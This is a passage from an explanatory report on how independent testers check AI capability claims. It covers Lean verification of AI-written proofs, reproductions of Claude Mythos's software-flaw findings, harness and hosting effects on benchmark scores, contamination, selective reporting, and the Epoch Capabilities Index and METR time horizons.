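| The model did this once | The output and a reliable way to check it |
| It succeeds this often | Many attempts, including the failures, with a version that doesn't change |
| It is better than another model | The same for both models, with comparable harnesses and budgets |
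| It is better because of a certain ingredient | Models trained with and without the ingredient, or access to the model's internals |
| More compute would make it better | Several models trained the same way with different amounts of compute |

Michaelov and colleagues made a table to help scientists decide whether a closed model is sufficient for their research. They find it sufficient for existence proofs, where one example shows that something is possible, and for producing solutions that someone can verify. They find it sufficient only in principle for measuring a model's performance or comparing it with others, because the company can change the model or its harness. They find it insufficient for explaining a model's internal mechanisms, and even open weights may not be enough for that without the training data or code.

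Outsiders also can't see how confident a closed model was in its answer. If a model suggests a diagnosis, a doctor would want to know how likely the model rated the alternatives. Researchers can estimate this from an open-weight model's probabilities. A fully closed model can write "80%" when asked, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that this number needn't match the probabilities the model computed.

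A single output is convincing evidence that a model can do something only if the model could not easily have guessed or copied it. One correct answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence because it could be a guess. A proof of an open problem is much stronger evidence, since there was no existing proof to copy.

### Checking a proof without the model

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people normally leave it to a computer.

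To use Lean, someone writes a theorem's statement and its proof as code. Lean turns the proof into elementary logical steps, and a program called the kernel checks that they follow the rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, so nobody needs access to the AI to check its proof.

The kernel cannot tell whether the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

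for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. It would be worse to accidentally write a difficult theorem in a form that made it trivially true, because Lean would then accept an easy proof of it.

People had written the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before anyone had the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof came with a four-page note but no paper.

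*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers checked the proof. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code and got the same file of raw proof steps. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers, some written in other programming languages, then accepted the raw proof. Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them, and Xena mentions that Lean had a bug that threatened the reliability of its checks.

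*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another check, run on the University of Waterloo's servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the model behind the proof, but he published his scripts so that anyone can repeat them. Five days after the original release, a group that included Anthropic employees posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

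Checking a formal proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the proof follows a 1995 account of the original argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. It therefore shows that an AI can translate a very difficult known proof into Lean, but not that the AI could have discovered the proof.

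A Lean proof may also leave out a paper's main theorem, or prove a statement that is hard to read. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and says that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Other theorems have statements that are hard to read. The startup Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most complicated definitions.

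Mathematicians can also check an AI's result by proving it again themselves. They did this with the method that OpenAI published in October 2026 for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices. Decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and OpenAI's method lowers it to 2.25. Proving a result again takes more work than compiling Lean code, but it shows that people have understood the idea.

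The Lean code for the Riemann proof establishes the full theorem, so mathematicians know that it is true, but they are still working out why. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three companies' AI systems, but the guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

### What a correct output leaves open

A correct proof does not show how many attempts it took. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

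chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. A model that solves it in 78% of attempts has the same chance with two. Both would probably produce a correct proof, but at $100 an attempt, the first model's search would cost up to $30,000 and the second's at most $200.

The choice of problems matters in the same way. OpenAI's 722 papers would be much more impressive if its models had tried 1,000 problems than if they had tried 100,000.

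Readers also can't easily tell from the output how much of the work people did. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, but the Lean code would be just as correct whether he had supplied every important idea or none. In software security, people seem to matter a good deal. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security companies got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings.

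Outsiders may not know which model they are discussing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had two versions, and that some early tests used a weaker one from before the announcement. People who said Mythos was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at hacking were often right about the version whose results they had seen. Cryptography could in principle show which model produced an output, but an output such as a proof or a program doesn't carry that evidence by itself.

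Organizers can settle some of these questions by fixing the problems and the time limit in advance. In February 2026, mathematicians held the First Proof challenge, using ten research problems they had kept unpublished. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the company's Aletheia system solved six in the week allowed, the best result in the challenge. Because the four failures are also visible, the result gives some indication of how typical a success is. It doesn't show how much each solution cost.

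Outside mathematics and programming, checking even a single output can be slow. Google DeepMind describes how its Co-Scientist system picked three existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Two of them worked in liver cells, while neither of the two drugs a Stanford researcher picked did. Researchers had to run an experiment to learn this, because the system's answer alone couldn't show it. Even then, results for five drugs in one kind of test are weak evidence of how good the system usually is.

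### Gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's problems. This earned 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI published the model's proofs, which three former medalists had graded for the company. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model. The Olympiad's own graders had marked Gemini's proofs.

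Official grading made only a limited difference, because any mathematician could read OpenAI's proofs and grade them again, and the official graders could judge only what Google DeepMind gave them. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said that correct proofs are valid whoever produces them, but that the organizers could not check how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced.

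The mathematician Terence Tao imagined a team leader who gives students days instead of hours, lets them work together, submits only their best solution and quietly withdraws them if they don't find one. Students who would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold under those rules, he said. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that their models had kept to the contest's four-and-a-half-hour time limits, but a model can make many attempts in parallel in that time.

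When the MathArena project first tested public models on the IMO 2025 problems, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got less than a third of the points, too few for bronze. Soon afterward, Huang and Yang got the same model to solve five of the six problems with a better harness, which made it look for errors in its own proofs and revise them until they repeatedly passed its checks (*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, 2025). The harness also worked with GPT-5 and Grok 4. In November 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which it said had also solved five.

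These later results make the original announcements easier to believe, as DeepSeek's R1 did for OpenAI's account of o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is stronger evidence than DeepSeekMath-V2's because Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the contest and cannot have been trained on the solutions, while DeepSeekMath-V2 came out four months after the contest, when solutions were widely available online. None of the later results shows how many attempts OpenAI's model needed.

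### Repeating Mythos's results with public models

Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws dangerous. It supported this claim with examples, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers had already fixed these flaws, so outsiders could confirm that they were real. But according to Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, more than 99% of the thousands of serious flaws Anthropic said Mythos had found were still undisclosed.

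Outsiders could not repeat the search with Mythos, so several groups tried to find the same flaws with public models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports a test in which the security company AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the relevant code for two of the flaws. All eight found the easier flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Many skeptics cited this test as evidence that Mythos was nothing special.

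But the models had a much easier task than Mythos. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Anthropic gave Mythos a whole program and essentially just asked it to find a security flaw. AISLE showed its models the right piece of code, and for the OpenBSD flaw its question also hinted at what was wrong. Fort acknowledges that the test doesn't show that small models could find and exploit such flaws by themselves.

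*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, another security company, measures how much this kind of help matters. Semgrep gave five models either the whole file that contained a flaw or only the relevant function, a short named section of the program. Vidoc Security also used whole files, but it had the model divide each file into chunks and had a separate copy of the model examine each chunk. Both companies tested Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often Opus 4.6 gave the right flaw as its main finding and explained it.

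| What Claude Opus 4.6 received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Whole file, divided into chunks (Vidoc Security) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Only the relevant function (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8, and partly in the other 7 |

The two companies graded answers differently, so small differences in the table mean little. But their headline claims about the same model were opposite. Semgrep wrote that public models couldn't find the flaws without very revealing hints, while Vidoc wrote that it had reproduced Anthropic's findings. The harness is probably the main reason they disagreed. Vidoc's results were also more mixed than its title suggests. GPT-5.4 never found the OpenBSD flaw, and neither model fully found two others that Vidoc tried. All three companies sell security tools, so they benefit if customers believe that the software around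 a model matters as much as the model.

University researchers got weaker results. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right file for each of six flaws, with no hints about what was wrong. Each model got three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The models often settled too early on other code that looked suspicious. David and Gervais may have tested a much older Claude model than they thought, because the model identifier they list belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. They also stress that their results don't refute Anthropic's account, because Anthropic used a larger search.

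At least one open-weight model has matched one of Mythos's finds. Using a harness for finding software flaws, described in *Code-Augur* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro found a flaw in an encryption library that Mythos had found earlier. This took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39.

### Why it helps to know where to look

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A model recognizes the flaw 90% of the time, but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the sound functions. It will look excellent if a tester shows it only the flawed function, but if it has to search the whole program, someone will have to sort through about 500 false alarms to find the one real flaw.

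Showing a model only the flawed function turns a search into a yes-or-no question, and a model that called every piece of code unsafe would get a perfect score. After a reader raised this problem, AISLE gave six of its models the FreeBSD function both before and after the fix. All six found the flaw in the old code every time. Five also reported a flaw at least once in the corrected code, and three of them did so in every run. Fort takes this as a reason to build better checks around the model. These false alarms also make AISLE's original result weaker evidence than it looked.

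A tester who already knows the answer helps the model in other ways, such as choosing a program that contains a serious flaw and stopping once the model finds it. Mythos had to find flaws that nobody knew were there, but some of its success may be due to the size of the search. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. It sees much clearer evidence of a leap in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

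### What a failure shows

Public models' successes prove that they can find these flaws under the conditions of the test, but their failures are much weaker evidence of what they cannot do. Even with everything held fixed, a model that succeeds 20% of the time has about a 17% chance (0.8^8) of failing eight times in a row. Changing the harness can affect results much more than chance does, as it did for Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD flaw and for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the Olympiad.

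Mythos has had disappointing results too. It found only one confirmed flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. AISLE says its own system then found six more, as well as three in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its scan. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws it found. But that test covered a single type of flaw, and Semgrep graded Mythos differently from the other models and used a version set up to look for many types. These results show that Mythos misses flaws, which matters to anyone who relies on it to secure a program, but they don't cast doubt on the flaws it did find.

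The same applies when a company reports that its model failed a test for a dangerous ability. The model failed with one harness and one budget, and someone who spends more or builds a better harness may get a different result.

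## Do independent tests agree with the scores companies report?

On simple question-and-answer tests, independent testers usually get close to the company's reported score. On agent tests, where the model takes many steps and uses tools, two honest testers can get scores 30 points apart because their harnesses differ. Even when scores match, they can be misleading, for example if the test questions were in the model's training data.

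### Repeating a simple test

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written to be hard even for scientists from other fields. It is one of the easiest benchmarks to repeat, but Epoch AI shows that testers must still make many choices.

The tester first picks a version of the model and how much effort it should spend on reasoning. For an open-weight model, the tester must also either run it on their own machines or pick a company to host it.

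The harness comes next. For GPQA, it is little more than an instruction to choose one of four answers, but the four testing programs that Epoch AI compared all word that instruction differently. Their default temperatures, which control how random the choice of each token is, range from 0 to 1. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers usually run the whole benchmark 8 to 32 times and average the scores.

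Then the tester grades the answers. For GPQA, a short program searches the response for the letter of the model's chosen answer, and can mark a correct answer wrong if the letter appears in an unexpected form. Programming benchmarks run the model's code against tests. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and changing the grader can change the score considerably.

Epoch AI varied the instruction and the temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but they varied about as much when it repeated a single setup. The exact wording of the instruction seems to matter little for current reasoning models on a simple test like this one.

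### Eight scores compared

Epoch AI also used GPQA to check whether companies exaggerate their scores. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own result with the published one.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
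| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed.

The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations, but it could have missed small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points mostly reflect luck in which 198 questions are on the test. But the companies used the same questions, so that luck affected both scores equally, and honest scores should agree more closely than the standard errors suggest. The comparison would not have caught a company that gained two points by publishing its best run. Six of the seven scores that companies published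 themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven are 1.1 points higher on average. That difference could be chance or a slight tendency to report good runs.

Gaps between company and independent scores are larger on agentic tests, though the evidence consists of individual cases. xAI reported 72% to 75% for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, according to the blog Live in the Future. The testing company Vals AI got 58.6% with a standard harness. On GPQA, xAI's score for the same model was within half a point of Epoch AI's.

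Such a gap can arise without dishonesty. Epoch AI finds that changing the harness alone changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The independent tester may also have the weaker harness. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that many of Epoch AI's scores then jumped, though the models were the same. Part of any gap between the old scores and the companies' scores would therefore have come from Epoch AI's harness rather than from companies exaggerating.

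Testers don't always run the same problems, either. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, but OpenAI ran only 477 of them for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties, and Epoch AI uses 484. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%, depending on how it would do on the other 23.

### When is a lead more than luck?

If a model has probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

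√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

The standard error of a score of 80% on 198 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. On a new set of equally hard questions, the model would score more than 5.6 points above or below 80% about one time in twenty.

Comparing two models involves two such errors. If each model took its own set of 198 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points (2.8 × √2). Two equally good models would then score at least three points apart almost half the time.

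Giving both models the same questions helps, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. A three-point lead on GPQA is six questions. Suppose there are 30 questions that only one model gets right, 18 by the leader and 12 by the other. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 36% of the time.

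Averaging over more runs reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but not the error that comes from which questions are on the test. At a score of 80%, a test with 50 questions has a standard error of 5.7 points. Reducing that to one point would take 1,600 questions. Very hard benchmarks tend to be small because experts have to write and check each question.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, has produced the clearest evidence of how much a harness can matter. It consists of small puzzle games, all of which humans can solve. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

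OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When that record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

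OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize responded that its standard setup keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. By September it was reporting two scores, one from a standard harness and one from a provider adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses each company's own tools for keeping reasoning and shortening long histories.

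| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

OpenAI's newest model leads with the adapter, while Anthropic's leads with the standard harness, so each company could truthfully advertise the best score. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2, which was presumably measured with the adapter.

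OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reported the 99.9% score. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, errs in the other direction by crediting only the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help from its harness in July but scored only 38.3%, on a different set of the games. Most of the improvement since then therefore came from the model.

The adapter score is a better guide to what a customer can get from GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI's products keep the model's reasoning, as the adapter does. The standard harness is better for comparing models without help from their makers' software, but it isn't completely neutral, because it discards reasoning that OpenAI trained its models to rely on. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had also used an older type of connection for OpenAI's models that lacked features available for Claude.

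Mixing the two harnesses can also exaggerate progress. In ARC Prize's results table, OpenAI's score rises from 7.78% in July, with the standard harness, to 99.95% in September, with the adapter. With the standard harness in both months, the score rose to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Reporting both scores with clear labels is the obvious remedy, but it's expensive. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, and the listed costs of those twelve runs total about $360,000, which few university groups could pay to test one model.

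### Which model did the tester get?

A re-test can also check a company's score only if the outsider and the company tested the same thing. Michaelov and colleagues describe two ways they can end up testing different things when the model is closed.

They call the first the versioning problem. Unannounced updates and retirements made older studies impossible to repeat, and a single name can also cover several models. GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the default could change when a new one came out. Companies don't always update all users at once, and some chat products adapt to each user's past conversations. Even an unchanged version can behave differently on different hardware, or if the company rounds the model's weights to make it cheaper to run. Companies rarely disclose these details.

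A company could largely fix this by letting researchers select an exact model version and promising to keep it available for some years. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that offered this with credible assurances. The company would have to keep expensive chips ready for old models that few customers want.

Researchers can at least record the model version and the date, but many don't. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers and found persistent gaps in how they recorded versions. Conferences give some papers badges for sharing their materials, but the code from those papers did not reliably run.

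The second difficulty is that outsiders can test only the whole product, so they can't tell which part produced a result. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. For example, a weaker model with a hidden calculator can beat a better one at arithmetic. Most chat products also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company, before the user's question. Anthropic is one of the few companies that publish any part of their system prompts. Since small changes in wording can change a model's answers, two products may score differently because of their instructions alone.

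A company could solve this by offering the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, but competitors would then see the model more clearly. Otherwise, researchers can test the whole product without making claims about why it does well.

Open weights solve both problems for testers who can run the model themselves. Most testers instead rent access from a hosting company, and Epoch AI found that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in its results for open-weight models. Some hosts cut answers off early or returned empty ones. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's service through an intermediary, the setting for reasoning effort got lost, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three effort levels. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, depending on the type of connection.

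Hosts make more mistakes with new models than with established ones, so the first independent scores for a new open-weight model, which get the most attention, are the most likely to be too low. Testers can avoid this by running the model on their own servers, as CAISI did, but most academic groups don't have enough chips for a model the size of GLM-5.2.

### Questions the model has seen

Re-testing a model on the same benchmark can't detect contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers will score as well for an independent tester as for the company.

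SWE-bench Verified shows how this can happen to a widely used test. Its problems come from public software projects, so the bug reports and the programmers' fixes are online. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and most major model releases then reported a score on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called it increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

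OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 59% of them, the tests that grade the answers could reject code that worked. Such flaws increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. If a test checks for a function name that the bug report never mentions, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, while one that fixes the bug in its own way will fail. Among the highest scores, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

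The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, didn't last long. Leading models' scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws too. Some of the rise must be real progress, since other evidence also shows that models got better at programming, but we can't tell how much from the public score alone.

The standard remedy is to keep the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports top scores only on its private and semi-private tasks. Outsiders can't test a closed model on fully private questions, because they have to send the questions to the company's servers. Entries in ARC Prize's competition must run offline, so the organizers can use tasks that no AI company has seen. They test closed models on the semi-private set and have to trust the company not to keep the questions, unless the test runs inside secure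 hardware.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the questions for mistakes. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified were found partly because its problems were public. A private test needs more work before its release, too. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. For ARC-AGI-3, it tested about 500 people and paid them $115 for each 90-minute session.

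A gap between public and private scores doesn't prove contamination either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same official harness. The model may have learned something about the public games, or those games may be easier.

### Choosing the best results

A company can mislead with accurate scores if it decides which ones to publish after seeing them. Suppose two equally good models are compared on 20 independent benchmarks, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 4 points on each. By luck alone, each model will lead by more than 4 points on about three of the benchmarks. A launch page that showed only the three where one model had such a lead would make that model look clearly better.

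Companies choose which results to show. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 as somewhat selected, and points to one that shows how much Claude Fable 5.2 costs at its highest effort setting. An October 2026 article in EconoTimes notes that OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work. Readers can't tell from a missing score whether the model did badly.

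An outside organization can reduce this problem by giving every model the same tests, whatever the results. Artificial Analysis did this for GPT-6.2 Astra on the day of its release and ranked it second to Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The ranking still depends on the settings. Mowshowitz points out that Fable 5.2 leads only at its highest effort level and ties with Astra at the next level down. To publish results this early, testers usually need access before the release, so they depend on the company's cooperation.

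Selection can also happen before a model appears on a leaderboard. Chatbot Arena shows people answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, under which

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let a few developers, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions of their own in the real Arena and found that a developer could gain an advantage even by submitting identical models, because identical models get different ratings by chance.

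Luck probably accounts for only a small part of the simulated 100-point gain. If ten identical models each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. A larger gain requires versions that differ in quality, and a company that builds ten and releases the best one ends up with a better model. The process was unfair because other developers got fewer tries and the public didn't know how many there had been.

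The Arena could remove the effect of luck by discarding the votes from private testing and rating the chosen version on new votes. It could also publish every version's score, but companies might then stop using the Arena for early tests.

New votes help only if the company releases the version it tested. In April 2025, Meta advertised the second-highest rating in the Arena for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. People could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd.

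### Who pays for the test?

FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems, raised a different concern, because OpenAI had funded the test and then reported the best score on it. Epoch AI, which created the test, disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, though Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

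The released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's score came from an earlier version that used more computing on each problem, and Epoch AI's re-test included newer problems. Many people saw the lower score as proof that the original was inflated, but the 25% may well have been accurate for a system that the public never got to use.

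Access to the problems could have helped OpenAI even if it never trained on them. A company that knows what a test contains can choose similar practice problems, or pick whichever version of its model does best. This is less of a reason to doubt the mathematical ability of recent models, because OpenAI's models have also solved open problems in mathematics. Outsiders may still wonder how much access helped GPT-6 Astra reach the 98% that OpenAI reports on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

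Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold some solutions from OpenAI, so that a model's score on those problems can be compared with its score on the rest. But this splits an already small test. If a model solves half of 250 problems whose solutions the company has and half of 50 whose solutions it lacks, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, so an unfair advantage of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. A larger held-back set would detect smaller advantages, but the funder would get fewer of the solutions it paid for, and independent funders would probably have to cover more of the cost.

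## How do outsiders measure progress over time?

No single test stays useful long enough to show how fast AI is improving. The first GPT models would score zero on FrontierMath, while current models get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. To measure progress over several years, outsiders therefore have to combine many tests. The two best-known results are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a scale of general ability, and METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks models can complete. Both show rapid progress that has sped up since 2024, though changes in the tests may account for part of the speedup.

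### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, s, is large if the questions are all about equally hard, because scores then rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 12% for a model with an ability of 130, 50% at 150, 88% at 170 and 98% at 190.

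Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a program estimates them all at once. It starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts the numbers to bring the predicted scores closer to the real ones. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models can still be compared despite the missing scores, as long as enough tests overlap. An old model and a current one may have no test in common, but a model from the years between may share one test with each. If that model is 20 points better than the old one and 15 points worse than the current one, the current model is 35 points better than the old one.

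Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. In the paper, Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to zero, which gave GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, to 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios between index scores are meaningless, and a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150.

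Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, according to the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 in November 2025, so the top score rose about 20 points in a year, compared with an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. Small differences between leading models are less certain, because the scores have margins of error. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4.

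One number also can't describe everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The choice of tests determines how much each skill counts toward the overall number. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double the weight of the skill it measures.

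### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculated time horizons on the 228 software tasks it used in the first half of 2026.

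METR paid software engineers to attempt the tasks, usually about four times each, and timed them. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so one slow engineer affects the result less.) METR could not get valid times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

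Each AI model then got the same instructions and worked alone, usually several times per task, while a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fitted a curve to the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(task length)

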